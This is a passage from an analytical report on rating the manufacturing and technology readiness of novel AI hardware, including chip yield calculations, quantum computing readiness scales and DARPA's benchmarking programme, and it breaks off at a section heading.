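The grid has changed as new risks have appeared. MxD's *Critical cyber criteria added to manufacturing readiness levels* describes an earlier edition of the Deskbook that added criteria for protecting factory computer networks, because an attacker could lower the quality of a product without anyone noticing. Mandelbaum and Patterson also wanted stronger criteria for parts that suppliers may stop making, but the group in charge of the grid planned to leave those out. An assessor of an optical chip that depends on one company's laser would still do well to ask whether that company may stop making it.

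When a risk area falls short of its target level, the team writes a manufacturing maturation plan, the counterpart of the technology maturation plan. Honeywell, which adapted the MRLs for its aerospace products, told GAO that the strength of this plan could matter more than the current level. The same would be true of a chip start-up at MRL 5, whose prospects depend heavily on whether it has booked a packaging line.

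### What happens when production starts too early

Much of the knowledge behind the MRLs was decades old. The working group drew on Navy handbooks, military standards and the car industry's quality rules, which programmes had applied inconsistently. The group found that the Pentagon's checklist for an early design review had 759 questions, only 27 of them mainly about manufacturing. The MRL 6 checklist for the same stage had 169 such questions.

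GAO measured the effects of this neglect and found that nearly two-thirds of the major programmes that entered production from 2000 onwards had average unit costs rise by more than 5% after the decision to start. More than half of the programmes then in production had been delayed after that point. In one of the worst cases, the Joint Air-to-Surface Standoff Missile, the Air Force cut its order by 8%, yet production costs rose by $561 million and the average cost per missile by 25%. The main contractor had not properly checked what lower-tier suppliers reported about their own capabilities, and some of the suppliers' parts were defective.

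The Navy and Bell Helicopter began low-rate production of upgraded H-1 helicopters before finishing operational testing, so workers had to correct faults on aircraft already on the assembly line. The upgrade also depended on rebuilding old airframes without the historical drawings, which became so slow and expensive that the programme bought new cabins for one of the two models. The maker of the Exoatmospheric Kill Vehicle, a missile interceptor, also started production before completing qualification tests. Engineers built the early batches by hand, so the vehicles differed from one another and will be hard to refurbish. A chip company that tunes each prototype individually could run into the same problem when it tries to write one set of instructions for a production line.

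GE Healthcare moved more slowly in developing a new material that turns X-rays into visible light in medical scanners. Its chemists tested thousands of compositions and consulted manufacturing staff before choosing one. After showing that the material had the right properties, the company built two pilot plants of increasing size to find out whether it could produce enough of the material at a sufficient yield. Its full-scale factory was ready 18 months before launch.

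GAO deliberately picked four weapons with known problems, and one of its two successful programmes, the Lakota helicopter, bought an aircraft whose design was already mature. The comparison therefore can't show how much MRLs would have saved. The Army credited MRLs with contributing to $426 million in benefits on seven programmes, but other improvements contributed too.

Even so, the military services resisted a 2008 draft policy that would have required assessments at major decision points, partly because they feared that a rating would be treated as a simple pass or fail. By 2022, according to Mandelbaum and Patterson, regulations required manufacturing readiness assessments throughout the Pentagon's buying process.

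GAO criticised the draft MRLs for allowing a programme to wait until MRL 9, when low-rate production had already begun, to bring its processes under control. The commercial firms it visited did this before they started production. Under the wording MITRE published in 2025, processes should be under control on the pilot line, at MRL 8. For a chip, this means the yield should be steady and predictable before the company promises deliveries.

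### Calculating yield

Yield is the share of manufactured chips that work to specification. A digital chip often fails because a speck of dust or a flaw in one layer has broken a circuit. If such defects land at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, a chip of area A receives A × D of them on average. Under the Poisson distribution, which describes independent random events, the chance that a chip has no defects is:

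Y = exp(−A·D)

A chip of 8 cm² is close to the largest that a standard lithography machine can print in one exposure. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the yield for a chip this size is exp(−0.8), or 45%. If the defect density is five times higher, at 0.5 per square centimetre, the yield falls to exp(−4), or about 2%, which leaves roughly one twenty-fifth as many working chips.

A standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 65 chips of this size. At the lower defect density, about 29 of them work, so a 10,000-chip cluster needs about 340 wafers. At the higher density, only about 1.2 chips per wafer work on average, and the same cluster needs about 8,400 wafers. If a finished wafer cost $10,000, for illustration, the silicon in each working chip would cost about $340 in the first case and $8,400 in the second. A laboratory could publish excellent results from either process, because it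 needs only one good chip.

Dividing the design into smaller chips can help. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, a chip of 2 cm² has a yield of 37%, so a company could assemble four good ones into a unit with the same total area, but it would have to test the chips first. If it joined four untested chips, the chance that all four worked would be 0.37⁴, bringing the yield back to about 2%.

The formula can underestimate yield because defects tend to cluster, which leaves more chips untouched, and because designers can include spare circuits. GPU makers routinely sell chips with some faulty cores switched off, and an analog memory grid could similarly have spare columns.

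For analog and photonic chips the formula can also be far too optimistic, because a chip without a single defect can still compute the wrong answer. Each interferometer in an optical chip, for example, has to split light evenly. Engineers describe how reliably a process stays within such a tolerance with the process capability index, which GAO had already recommended to the Pentagon in 2002:

Cpk = (distance from the average to the nearest limit) / (3 × standard deviation)

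Suppose a splitter should send 50% of the light each way, and anything from 48% to 52% is acceptable. If the factory's average is 50.5% and the standard deviation is 0.5 points, Cpk is 1.5 / 1.5, or 1. About 1.35 splitters in 1,000 then exceed the upper limit, assuming a normal distribution. A mesh for 64 channels of light has 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 interferometers. If each has one independent splitting error, only about 7% of chips would have every interferometer within tolerance. Cutting the standard deviation to 0.375 points would raise Cpk to 1.33 and the share of chips fully within tolerance to 94%.

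Calibration can correct many of the chips that miss this standard, because adjusting the delays in a mesh compensates for some uneven splitters. The benefit may not last, because heat and drift move the weights again. For example, a chip might tolerate a 2% error in its weights, leave the factory with a 1% error, and drift by another 0.1 percentage points a week. It would pass every test on its first day but fail after ten weeks unless someone recalibrated it. A yield figure for an analog chip should therefore state the tolerance, temperature and time since calibration.

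### Packaging, testing and calibration

Packaging connects a bare chip to power, data and cooling and protects it from damage. A photonic chip also needs light. Silicon emits light poorly, so the laser is usually made of a different material, and the maker has to attach it to the chip or bring its light in through optical fibres. The fibres often have to line up with the chip's waveguides to within about a micrometre, a much tighter tolerance than for most electrical connections.

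Small failure rates also compound in packaging. If a chip needs 16 separate fibre connections and each succeeds 98% of the time, all 16 work in about 72% of packages. Combined with the 45% yield of the 8 cm² chip, that means about a third of the original chips end up in working packages. A packaging failure also costs more than a failed chip, because it wastes a chip that had already passed its tests.

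The time it takes to test and calibrate each chip hardly matters in a laboratory, but it matters in volume production. Suppose a technician needs one hour on an optical tester to measure a chip and set its delays. Ten prototypes take ten hours. For 10,000 chips, one tester running around the clock would need nearly 14 months, and finishing in a week would take 60 testers. Automation, better design or less variation between chips can shorten the hour, but the team has to show that the faster procedure works. The MRL criteria list test equipment in its own row, under facilities, and a foundry's figures for finished wafers may not cover it.

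### Does a "CMOS-compatible" chip inherit the foundry's readiness?

CMOS is the standard technology for making digital chips. Companies often call a new device "CMOS-compatible" to suggest that existing factories could easily produce it. The phrase has no fixed meaning. It may mean only that the new materials won't contaminate a factory's tools, or that the device survives the temperatures of the normal process. It may also mean that a foundry has already made the device with its standard steps and materials, which is a much stronger claim.

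A foundry's MRL 10 applies to the products it already makes. A new chip benefits from the foundry's cleanrooms, trained staff, working lithography and system for tracing defects, which help with facilities, workforce and quality management. The company developing the chip still has to show that its design is stable, that its devices stay within their tolerances, and that the packaged product meets its cost target. It also needs separate evidence for any extra material or process step.

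The kill-vehicle programme shows that a factory's experience with one product can be of little use in making another. According to GAO, the contractor's assembly workers had learned to build tactical missiles on a high-rate line and weren't sufficiently trained for cleanroom work. The contractor also had to retool its plant late in development.

Two results from quantum computing test the claim more fairly, because both involved a new kind of device made on 300 mm wafers, the size modern chip factories use. *A manufacturable platform for photonic quantum computing* (2025) describes chips that PsiQuantum, a company that builds quantum computers that use light, made at the commercial foundry GlobalFoundries. The circuits produced, steered and detected single photons. They also sent a qubit from one chip to another with 99.72% fidelity, a measure of how closely the result matches the intended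 state.

That is strong evidence that a commercial foundry can make the main parts. But the headline figures come from small test circuits with one or two qubits and don't include the share of chips that work. They also count only the cases in which the photons arrived. Lost photons would matter in a useful machine, and PsiQuantum previewed better waveguides, sources, detectors and switches to reduce the loss or cope with it. The switches use barium titanate, which isn't a standard material in digital chips. Production would need all of these parts in one repeatable process, along with packaging that loses little light. The company expects a useful machine to need millions of components.

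*Industry-compatible silicon spin-qubit unit cells exceeding 99% fidelity* (Steinacker et al., *Nature*, 2025) reports tests of four silicon devices, each with two qubits, that store each qubit in the spin of an electron. Imec, a Belgian research centre, made the devices on its 300 mm wafer line with standard semiconductor tools. All four performed one- and two-qubit operations with more than 99% fidelity. Earlier devices from university cleanrooms had reached similar quality, but it had been unclear whether a foundry could reproduce it.

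Four successes are too few to establish a yield. Even if the researchers had picked the four devices at random, a process in which only 47% of devices worked would still produce four good ones in a row about 5% of the time. Large chips need a much higher yield. If 99.9% of two-qubit cells worked, a chip with 1,000 cells and no spares would work only 37% of the time. The study also traced a significant part of the remaining error to silicon atoms whose nuclei carry spin, and recommended purer silicon. Ordinary digital chips don't need this purer silicon, so a device that can be made with a CMOS factory's tools may still need a special supply of material.

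Both results are evidence of production outside a university laboratory, as MRL 5 requires, but neither shows a pilot line producing complete processors at a known yield and cost. How well the qubits perform as parts of a computer is a separate question of technology readiness.

### Reading a gap between TRL and MRL

Suppose the team that rated the optical accelerator now looks at how its parts are made. It adds the package, which the list of critical technologies had left out. The details are again invented:

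| Part | TRL | MRL | Manufacturing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical core | 5 | 5 | A foundry makes it in shared wafer runs |
| Laser | 8 | 8 | The supplier's pilot line has a steady yield |
| Converters | 8 | 8 | The same |
| Memory link | 9 | 10 | Several companies sell it in volume |
| Package | Not rated | 4 | Technicians attach the fibres by hand in a laboratory |
| Compiler | 4 | None | Software has no factory process to rate |

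The package limits the hardware to MRL 4. The complete accelerator may have a lower MRL, because the Department of Defense expects a minimum TRL for each MRL. The minimum for MRL 4 is TRL 4, and under the strict reading the accelerator is only at TRL 3, since the compiler has never run on the optical core. Finishing the compiler would raise the TRL but would not make the fibres easier to attach.

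If a product's TRL is much higher than its MRL, the technology works but only a few copies may exist. A few copies may be enough for a scientific instrument, but not for a cluster of AI accelerators.

Because each MRL requires a minimum TRL, a single product's MRL can't properly be far ahead of its TRL. A high MRL next to a low TRL usually means the two levels refer to different products, such as optical links and an optical processor made on the same foundry production line.

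iNEMI's *Common Definitions of Manufacturing and Technology Readiness Levels* (2023) goes further and says that neither level can, in practice, be more than one or two points ahead of the other. That is a reasonable rule for mass-market electronics, but a one-off space probe can reach TRL 9 without any production line. Subtracting the two numbers is misleading anyway, since one scale has nine levels and the other ten. GAO's chart places TRL 7 beside both MRL 7 and MRL 8, and TRL 9 beside MRL 10. The official definitions don't match the chart exactly either, because they expect TRL 9 already at MRL 9.

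The size of the possible gap also depends on the rated use. A company could put 30 hand-tuned chips into cameras and reach TRL 7 with very little manufacturing capacity. For frontier training, TRL 7 requires a cluster at or near full scale. That means thousands of chips, and making them probably requires something close to a low-rate production line. A claim of TRL 7 for frontier training from a company at MRL 5 is suspect, because it is hard to see where the chips would have come from.

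### Buyers, requirements and users

A product can reach the top of both scales and still find no customers. New military technologies often stall between the prototype and regular use, in what people in the field call the "valley of death". MITRE argues that this is usually a series of smaller gaps, which it calls "ditches of death", and that most of them concern organisations and programmes more than engineering. It therefore worked with a Pentagon energy-innovation office to add three scales of nine levels each. MITRE's *TMaF Overview* (2025) defines them in detail:

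| Scale | Level 5 | Level 9 | Rough equivalent of level 9 for an AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition confidence (buyers) | A programme office has expressed interest and named a contact | The office has taken over the technology and its funding | A cloud company has put the chip in its purchasing plan and budget |
| Requirements readiness | A senior commander has listed the need as a priority | An approved requirement has funding | A developer has a funded workload that needs the chip |
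| Warfighter readiness (users) | Troops try the technology in an exercise and help to shape the rules for using it | Units use it as part of their normal work | Engineers run their everyday models on it |

The levels distinguish interest from commitment. On the buyer scale, a project whose buyer attends regular meetings is at about level 5, and it reaches level 8 only with a signed agreement and committed money. A cloud provider's letter of intent to a chip company would belong in the middle of this scale, even if the provider is well known. On the requirements scale, an approved need without funding can go no higher than level 8.

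These scales fit a commercial chip less neatly than a weapon, because one large AI developer may be the buyer, the source of the requirement and the user. Engineers who have built their software around GPUs may still refuse to rewrite it for a chip their own company has bought, so the user scale is worth keeping separate. The Pentagon office adopted the framework for choosing and managing its projects in fiscal year 2025, which shows that managers find the scales useful, but there is little evidence yet that a high score predicts adoption.

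## Rating quantum computers

Quantum computing has a longer record of readiness ratings than any other new kind of computing hardware. Between 2022 and 2026, raters placed it anywhere from level 3 to level 6 or above, mostly because they were rating different things and using different scales.

Quantum computers are also harder to rate because the term covers several very different machines. A superconducting qubit is a tiny electrical circuit cooled to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero. Trapped-ion machines hold charged atoms in electromagnetic fields, and neutral-atom machines hold uncharged ones in laser light. Photonic machines use particles of light, while solid-state machines use the spin of single electrons or of defects in a crystal such as diamond. Microsoft is pursuing topological qubits, which in theory would be far less sensitive to noise. Quantum annealers are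 special-purpose machines for optimisation. They start in the known solution of an easy problem and slowly change that problem into the hard one to be solved.

### A scale written for qubits

The best-known quantum scale comes from Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research centre. Michielsen (2021), in *State of the Art*, a set of slides for a supercomputing workshop, credits these quantum technology readiness levels (QTRLs) to herself and Thomas Lippert, both of Jülich. The scale is at least three years older than the slides, because Baek, Hwang and colleagues (2018), in *R&D Status of Quantum Computing Technology*, printed nine matching levels in a Korean review. The full definitions appear in a study for the European Space Agency (ESA) by Nath, Guth Jarkovsky and Weber (2023), in *Machines Roadmap Assessment Report (WP3)*. In plain words, they are:

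| QTRL | What has happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | Theorists have formulated the framework for this kind of quantum computing |
| 2 | They have studied the basic principles of the device and worked out applications or algorithms, with little or no experimental support |
| 3 | Laboratories have made imperfect physical qubits |
| 4 | Laboratories have made systems of several qubits and tested them with the classical electronics that control them |
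| 5 | A small processor without error correction runs benchmark algorithms |
| 6 | A small processor with error correction does the same |
| 7 | A prototype solves small but relevant problems in a user's environment |
| 8 | A scalable machine is complete and has passed its tests |
| 9 | Quantum computers exceed the power of classical computers for general problems, or annealers do so for specific problems |

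Level 9 differs most from NASA's scale. A technology reaches NASA's TRL 9 by doing its real job successfully, even if a cheaper or faster alternative exists. QTRL 9 requires a quantum computer to beat its classical competitors, so it measures how good the technology is as well as how mature it is. The requirement also gets harder to meet as classical computing improves. A quantum computer could reach QTRL 9 and then drop back, without any change to the machine, because someone had found a better algorithm for GPUs.

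The phrase "general problems" is also ambiguous. Quantum computers have a known advantage only on certain kinds of problem, so on a literal reading no machine may ever reach level 9. Jülich probably meant that a general-purpose machine should beat classical computers on a reasonable range of problems. *Building a quantum-ready ecosystem* (Purohit, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) paraphrases the requirement as beating them "in specific problems", which is a much easier test. Assessors would have to say which reading they are using.

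The two scales also differ, less obviously, at their middle levels. NASA's levels 5 and 6 both require tests in a relevant environment. QTRLs 5 and 6 require a small processor, rigorous testing and, at level 6, error correction, but they don't mention the environment. A processor could therefore reach QTRL 6 even if it has never left the laboratory and only its builders can operate it. On NASA's scale, the same processor might rate a 4 for a commercial computing job, because its basic parts work together on a bench.

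Purohit and colleagues use the name QTRL for a second scale, which covers quantum sensors and communication as well as computers. It stays close to the ordinary TRLs, and its level 9 means successful use in the real world, even if the technology doesn't outperform existing alternatives. "QTRL 9" can therefore mean either that a quantum computer has overtaken classical machines or that customers are using it. They also propose a separate scale for commercial readiness.

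Other variants rate applications and organisations. *Quantum utility* (2023) sets out five application readiness levels for quantum programs, starting with any idea for an application. It also lists practical obstacles that can stop an algorithm from running well on real hardware, such as noise and limits on which qubits can interact. *Quantum Organisational Readiness Levels* (2025) rates how prepared an organisation is to use quantum computing, but cautions that moving up level by level isn't always sensible, because progress in the field is uneven and an organisation may have to follow parallel tracks or reverse direction. Similarly, a hardware company that switches to a different type of qubit may fall several levels, even if the switch improves its chances of success.

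### The 2023 ratings for the European Space Agency

ESA wanted to know which quantum computers might eventually help with Earth observation, for example by planning satellite missions or analysing images. Nath and colleagues rated seven kinds of machine on the Jülich scale and forecast where most of them would be in 5 to 10 years:

| Kind of machine | QTRL in 2023 | Forecast | Main reason for the 2023 rating |
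|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting | 5–6 | 8–9 | Small machines had solved toy problems, and error-correction experiments had succeeded |
| Trapped ions | 5–6 | 8 | The same, with operations between error-protected qubits |
| Solid-state | 5–6 | 8–9 | Small processors had solved toy problems and corrected errors |
| Neutral atoms | 5 | 7–8 | Machines had solved toy problems but had not reached level 6 |
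| Photonic | 5 | 8 | Special-purpose machines had performed a sampling task |
| Superconducting annealers | 5 | None | Many experiments, with only primitive error correction |
| Topological | 2 | 3–4 | Nobody had conclusively demonstrated a qubit |

The photonic rating is the most misleading. The 5 applies to machines that send photons through a network of optical paths and record where they come out. This is hard to simulate on an ordinary computer, but such machines can't run arbitrary quantum programs. Nath and colleagues gave photonic computers that could do so a QTRL of only 3, so using the 5 in a comparison of general-purpose computers would overstate the technology by two levels.

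Nath and colleagues acknowledged that the scale's main weakness was that the major platforms were all at about the same level, which made it hard to learn anything useful about them from their QTRLs. They added that this didn't mean the platforms were equally advanced. To distinguish between them, they used measurements such as the time that one run of an algorithm takes, and the number of qubits combined with the accuracy of two-qubit operations. They found that trapped ions and neutral atoms were about 1,000 times slower than superconducting qubits.

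That choice of measurements mattered because the study's main authors worked for IQM, a company that builds superconducting computers. They concluded that superconducting technology seemed to be "the only viable candidate" for both the near and the long term, and called IQM's machines best in class for near-term use. A Jülich researcher was among those who checked the report, and the authors conceded that the overall comparison was partly subjective and speculative. Even so, the weight they gave to speed suited their employer. A company selling trapped-ion machines could have stressed accuracy and the ability to connect any two qubits, on which the report rated ions very highly.

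Later results also went against some of the study's doubts about IQM's competitors. Nath and colleagues saw obstacles to scaling neutral-atom processors beyond several hundred qubits and described scaling trapped ions past 100 as hard. By December 2025, the largest neutral-atom systems had thousands of atoms and the largest ion systems had hundreds, according to *Challenges and opportunities for quantum information hardware*, a review in *Science* (Awschalom, Bernien and colleagues, 2025). A large array of atoms is not necessarily a good computer, but both platforms had also run algorithms on error-protected qubits. An assessor could reasonably have moved neutral atoms up to QTRL 6, which would have brought the leading platforms even closer together on the scale.

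### How much one level can hide

QTRL 6 covers a huge range of machines because it requires only a "small" processor with error correction. In error correction, a machine spreads the information of one reliable logical qubit over many unreliable physical ones and repeatedly checks them for faults. In a common design called the surface code, the number of physical qubits is:

N = 2d² − 1

Here d is the code distance, a measure of the logical qubit's redundancy. Awschalom and colleagues describe an experiment with superconducting qubits at distances 3, 5 and 7, which used 17, 49 and 97 physical qubits. Each increase in distance cut the logical error rate by more than half. This was important because adding qubits also adds places for errors to occur, and if the qubits aren't good enough, a larger code raises the logical error rate.

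A machine for industrial chemistry or for factoring large numbers would need much lower error rates. Awschalom and colleagues cite estimates of thousands to tens of thousands of logical qubits performing billions to trillions of operations. For illustration, if a logical qubit at distance 7 fails once in 1,000 cycles and the machine needs a rate of one failure in a trillion cycles, the error rate must fall by a factor of a billion, or about 2³⁰. If the error rate halves each time the distance increases by two, the distance must increase by 60, to 67. Each logical qubit would then require 2 × 67² − 1 = 8,977 physical qubits, and 1,000 logical qubits would require about nine million.

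Better physical qubits reduce this number sharply. If each step divided the error rate by four, 15 steps would be enough, and a logical qubit at distance 37 would need 2,737 physical qubits. Both the 97-qubit experiment and a machine ten times its size could be at QTRL 6, while the useful machine might be tens of thousands of times larger. A rating that included the logical error rate and the number of logical qubits would show much more clearly how much progress is still needed than the level alone.

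Scaling up also brings problems that barely exist in a small processor. Most kinds of qubit need one to three wires or laser channels each. Awschalom and colleagues estimate that roughly 1,000 to 10,000 superconducting qubits and their wiring can fit in a commonly available refrigerator, so a machine with millions of qubits would need larger refrigerators or many linked together. Links between modules would have to carry quantum states accurately and fast enough for the machine to work as one computer. The Jülich scale has no level for such links, even though they could easily become the weakest component.

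### Ratings taken from chatbots

Awschalom and colleagues also published their own table of TRLs, covering six hardware platforms and four uses (computing, simulation, networking and sensing). They got the ratings by asking ChatGPT and Gemini, because the field has no agreed measure of progress and they wanted "an external, aggregated view". The chatbots gave ranges, the lowest being 3–4 and the highest 8–9.

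Quantum Zeitgeist's *When will quantum technologies become part of everyday life?* reports that the leading platform differed by use, with superconducting qubits ranked first for computing, neutral atoms for simulation, photonic qubits for networking and spin defects for sensing. This pattern is plausible and shows the value of rating each use separately. A single score for neutral atoms would have hidden the difference between imitating a physical system, which these machines do well, and running arbitrary programs.

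The authors gave two caveats. First, a TRL depends on what counts as a prototype and an operational environment, and nobody can fully define these terms until the main applications are known. They therefore present the table as a snapshot comparing the platforms, which gives little indication of how close any of them is to its most advanced use. Second, a system with a high TRL has worked as a whole outside the laboratory, but it may still perform very poorly, as Intel's first microprocessor did in 1971. They note that today's cloud-based quantum computers have a fairly high TRL for research and education but are far from the error-correcting machines that commercial use would require.

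Both caveats apply to any TRL for quantum hardware, but asking a chatbot for one adds other problems. A chatbot's range lacks the references to particular tests that GAO requires, unless the user asks for them and checks them. Language models also learn from company announcements, news stories and older ratings, many of which repeat each other, so a chatbot's answer may depend more on how often people have made a claim than on how well they have supported it. The *Science* table could make this worse, because later models will probably train on it and repeat its numbers as if they were independent evidence.

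Agreement between the two chatbots would be weak support for the ratings, since they probably learned from many of the same documents. The authors attribute the width of the ranges partly to differences between subfields within each category, so a range of 4–6 might mean that one type of device is at 4 and another at 6, not that the raters were unsure about a single device.

AI models have improved a great deal since 2025 and could now help with an assessment, for example by finding test reports and listing what each test left out. But even a more capable model would need the user to specify which use of the hardware to rate. If the question is only "What is the TRL of superconducting qubits?", a good response would be to ask about their intended use.

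### How the field can also be at TRL 3

In March 2026, three months after the *Science* review, Vrtiak, Baten and Torres-Knoop put quantum computing as a whole at approximately TRL 3 in *Rethinking Reproducibility in the Classical (HPC)-Quantum Era*. Their paper is about how scientists can repeat each other's computations, and mentions readiness only to explain why quantum results are hard to reproduce. They didn't assess the hardware themselves, but cited Purohit and colleagues' 2023 paper and a European standards roadmap from the same year for the rating.

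Purohit and colleagues were in turn reporting the view at Quantum.Tech, a 2022 conference in Boston, where quantum computing "was seen to be at QTRL 3". The 2026 figure therefore seems to be largely a four-year-old opinion, from before the experiment in which larger codes reduced the error rate and before much of the work with logical qubits on ions and neutral atoms.

The rating of 3 was also hard to reconcile with Purohit and colleagues' own definitions. Their level 5 includes testing quantum algorithms on prototype processors, which companies were already doing in 2023. Their examples for level 9 include "the commercial availability of quantum computing services", and several companies were already selling time on quantum computers over the internet, so a generous reader could have given the field a 9. The conference participants clearly had something more ambitious in mind, probably a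 machine that does useful work a classical computer can't.

WKO's *Quantum Computing*, an entry in an innovation map from Austria's chamber of commerce, rates the technology at 4, for work in a laboratory environment. An average of the 3, the 4 and the ESA study's 5–6 would not be useful, because the three ratings follow different definitions and describe different achievements.

Most of the disagreement disappears once the rated use is fixed. Take a superconducting computer with about 100 physical qubits that anyone can use through the cloud. On the ordinary TRL scale, and on the evidence in the *Science* review, an assessor might rate it like this:

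| Rated use | Evidence | Plausible TRL |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching and research through the cloud | Students and scientists already run programs on such machines | 8–9 |
| Industrial chemistry or factoring large numbers | Laboratories have demonstrated error correction and small algorithms on logical qubits | 3–4 |
| Training frontier AI | Theorists have proposed algorithms that might help under certain conditions | 2 at most |

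For the first use, the operational environment is a cloud service with real customers, and the machine already works there. For industrial chemistry, a relevant environment must include long computations on many logical qubits, because errors that hardly matter in a short program can ruin a long one. No small processor can reproduce those conditions. A strict assessor could therefore defend a rating of 3 for this use in 2026, but would need stronger evidence than a conference held in 2022.

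Scale matters more for quantum computers than it did for the camera chip, where an assessor could learn most of what they needed from one prototype. Physicists can test a 100-qubit machine thoroughly and still learn little about whether a million qubits can work together. Foundry-made qubits suggest that factories could produce the parts, but they don't resolve this question.

### DARPA replaces the level with a test

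The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, has tried to avoid these arguments by doing without levels. Its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative applies one test to every type of quantum computer: can the company build a machine by 2033 whose computations are worth more than it costs? Companies pass through three stages, and the most that each can receive rises with the evidence it has to supply:

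| Stage | What the company has to show | Funding cap |
|---|---|---|
| A | A plausible design for a useful quantum computer | $1 million |
| B | A detailed research plan for building it, including the main risks and how to reduce them | $15 million |
| C | That the design can be built and will work as intended, under independent checks and tests | $300 million |

Six companies were in Stage C as of October 2026. If all six received the maximum, that stage would cost DARPA $1.8 billion. The agency estimates that success by at least one company is more likely than not.

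DARPA could make this estimate while expecting each individual company to fail. If the estimate applied to the six companies alone, and each had the same independent chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − (1 − p)⁶, which exceeds 50% once p is about 11%. In practice their chances are linked, since a flaw in the common theory of error correction, or a shortage of a part they all need, could stop several of them together. Each company would then need a better than 11% chance for the estimate to be right.

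DARPA's test of whether a quantum computer is worth more than it costs covers many things that a TRL leaves out. Suppose a machine costs $1 billion to build and $100 million a year to run for five years. Its results must then be worth more than $1.5 billion. If a GPU cluster could produce the same results for $10 million, nobody should value them at much more than that. The test therefore includes the comparison with classical computers that Jülich put into QTRL 9, but makes it in terms of money and so avoids having to define a "general problem". It also covers manufacturing, because a machine made by hand at enormous expense would probably fail the test.

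The test has other advantages over a TRL. Photonic and trapped-ion designs must meet the same requirement, so neither benefits from a definition that suits its hardware. Because the test sets a date, a company must show how the parts of its plan fit into a schedule. The initiative's experts can also examine confidential designs and test results that an outside rater would never see. In this respect the initiative resembles the independent assessment that GAO recommends, but it has far more funding.

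DARPA's method assesses a company's plan for a future machine, while a TRL records what engineers have already demonstrated. A company can enter Stage C because its plan has survived close examination, even if its present hardware would get a TRL of 3 or 4 for the intended use. Treating Stage C as a high readiness level would be a serious mistake, because the stage only supports the claim that a path to a useful machine exists, and experienced engineers have often been wrong about such paths.

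The initiative also publishes little beyond which companies have advanced, so outsiders mostly don't learn which component limits each design. A company that hasn't advanced may have a poor design, may need more time, or may never have applied. The initiative doesn't survey the world's quantum computers, so it can't be used to rule out progress by a Chinese laboratory. Under its single deadline, a machine that becomes worthwhile in 2034 counts as a failure, although the extra year might make little difference to a regulator.

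The value in the test is also hard to measure. A simulation that helps chemists find a better catalyst could be worth billions of dollars or nothing, depending on what happens later in the laboratory and the market. Two competent teams could accept the same engineering evidence and still disagree about whether the machine will pay for itself. The initiative is probably most useful to policymakers as a check on company claims, alongside a rating of what the hardware has done so far.

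### Would a working quantum computer speed up AI training?

A quantum computer could pass DARPA's test by simulating molecules and still be useless for training a language model. Even assuming engineers solve the problem of errors, the evidence that a quantum computer would speed up frontier training is thin and mostly theoretical.

Slow hardware is a large handicap for quantum computers. Awschalom and colleagues put one cycle of error correction on superconducting qubits, which are among the fastest, at about a microsecond. They put the speed of one Nvidia Blackwell GPU at 14 to 18 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, or about 15 billion per microsecond. A quantum algorithm has to save an enormous number of steps to make up for this difference, and even more to compete with a training cluster, which has thousands of GPUs.

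Reading out the answer can be just as slow. A quantum computer that multiplies a list of 10,000 numbers by a 10,000 × 10,000 table of weights could represent the 10,000 results in the amplitudes of only 14 qubits, because 2¹⁴ is 16,384. But a measurement returns 14 ordinary bits and destroys the state. Recovering the whole list with an overall error of about 10% would take on the order of a million runs by straightforward measurement, or about 17 minutes at one millisecond a run. A GPU does the 100 million multiplications in well under a millisecond, including the time to fetch the weights.

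Quantum algorithms are designed to avoid this cost by keeping intermediate results in quantum form and measuring only a small final answer. This is difficult when training a neural network, because the network applies nonlinear functions between its layers and quantum operations are linear until someone measures the result. Training also has to produce billions of ordinary numbers, the finished weights, which then have to run on ordinary chips.

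Loading the data is also a problem. One of ESA's tasks was to find matching points in satellite images of 3,099 × 2,329 pixels. According to Nath and colleagues, processing a whole image at once would take millions of qubits, although a program could divide it into small pieces. Another task used the quantum Fourier transform, which can process a huge amount of data with only 13 to 32 logical qubits, but they noted that it still needed theoretical progress on moving the data in and out.

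Some of the machine-learning circuits in the ESA study were small enough to run on quantum computers in 2023. One acted on four qubits, so an ordinary laptop could simulate it by tracking 16 amplitudes. Running such a circuit shows that the hardware can be used in a machine-learning program, but not that it makes the program faster or better.

Direct comparisons with classical models have been discouraging. Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld (2024), in *Better than classical?*, tested 12 popular quantum machine-learning models on 160 small datasets and found that standard classical models generally did better. Removing entanglement, the quantum link between qubits, often left a model's performance the same or improved it. This is good evidence against claims that small quantum models already have an advantage. It is weaker evidence about large error-corrected machines, which might run algorithms that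 nobody can test at this small scale.

The most relevant theoretical argument on the other side comes from Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards provably efficient quantum algorithms for large-scale machine-learning models*. They studied gradient descent, the standard method of training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's error. For some models, they showed that the cost on an error-corrected quantum computer would grow roughly as:

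T² × polylog(n)

T is the number of training steps, n is the number of weights, and polylog(n) means some power of the logarithm of n. On an ordinary computer, the computation needed to train a dense model grows at least in proportion to n, so the reduction could in principle be huge for very large models. The result requires most of the weights to be zero, the learning steps to be small, and the training process to damp out disturbances. Liu and colleagues examined models with 7 million to 103 million weights and found that an advantage might be possible early in training, after unneeded weights are removed.

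The formula leaves out factors that determine whether this would help in practice. If a model had a trillion weights and trained for 100,000 steps, and each operation the formula counts took one microsecond, training would last about five days if polylog(n) were log₂ n, or about 40. It would last about 20 years if polylog(n) were the cube of that. Such a formula shows that a speed-up is conceivable, but not that a real machine would beat a GPU cluster. Today's frontier models also may not meet the conditions.

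For frontier training, quantum computing has a worked-out proposal but no supporting experiment, which matches the definition of TRL 2. A strict assessor might stop at TRL 1 because the proposal applies to models unlike those developers train. The rating would rise to 3 if someone demonstrated the critical step on real logical qubits and showed that the method would still outperform classical hardware at a useful size after fully counting the time for loading and reading data.

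Quantum computers could affect AI without speeding up training itself, for instance by simulating molecules to produce training data. Engineers already use machine learning to help calibrate qubits, so for now AI may be helping quantum computing more than quantum computing helps AI. Governments also have reasons to place export controls on quantum computers, such as codebreaking, that don't depend on whether the machines can ever train a language model.

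## Rating photonic, analog and neuromorphic AI chips

Several photonic, analog and neuromorphic chips already run neural networks, but hardly anyone has published a readiness rating for a named chip, and no government agency seems to have issued one. Quantum computers, by contrast, have many readiness ratings but little proven use in AI.

### The few published ratings

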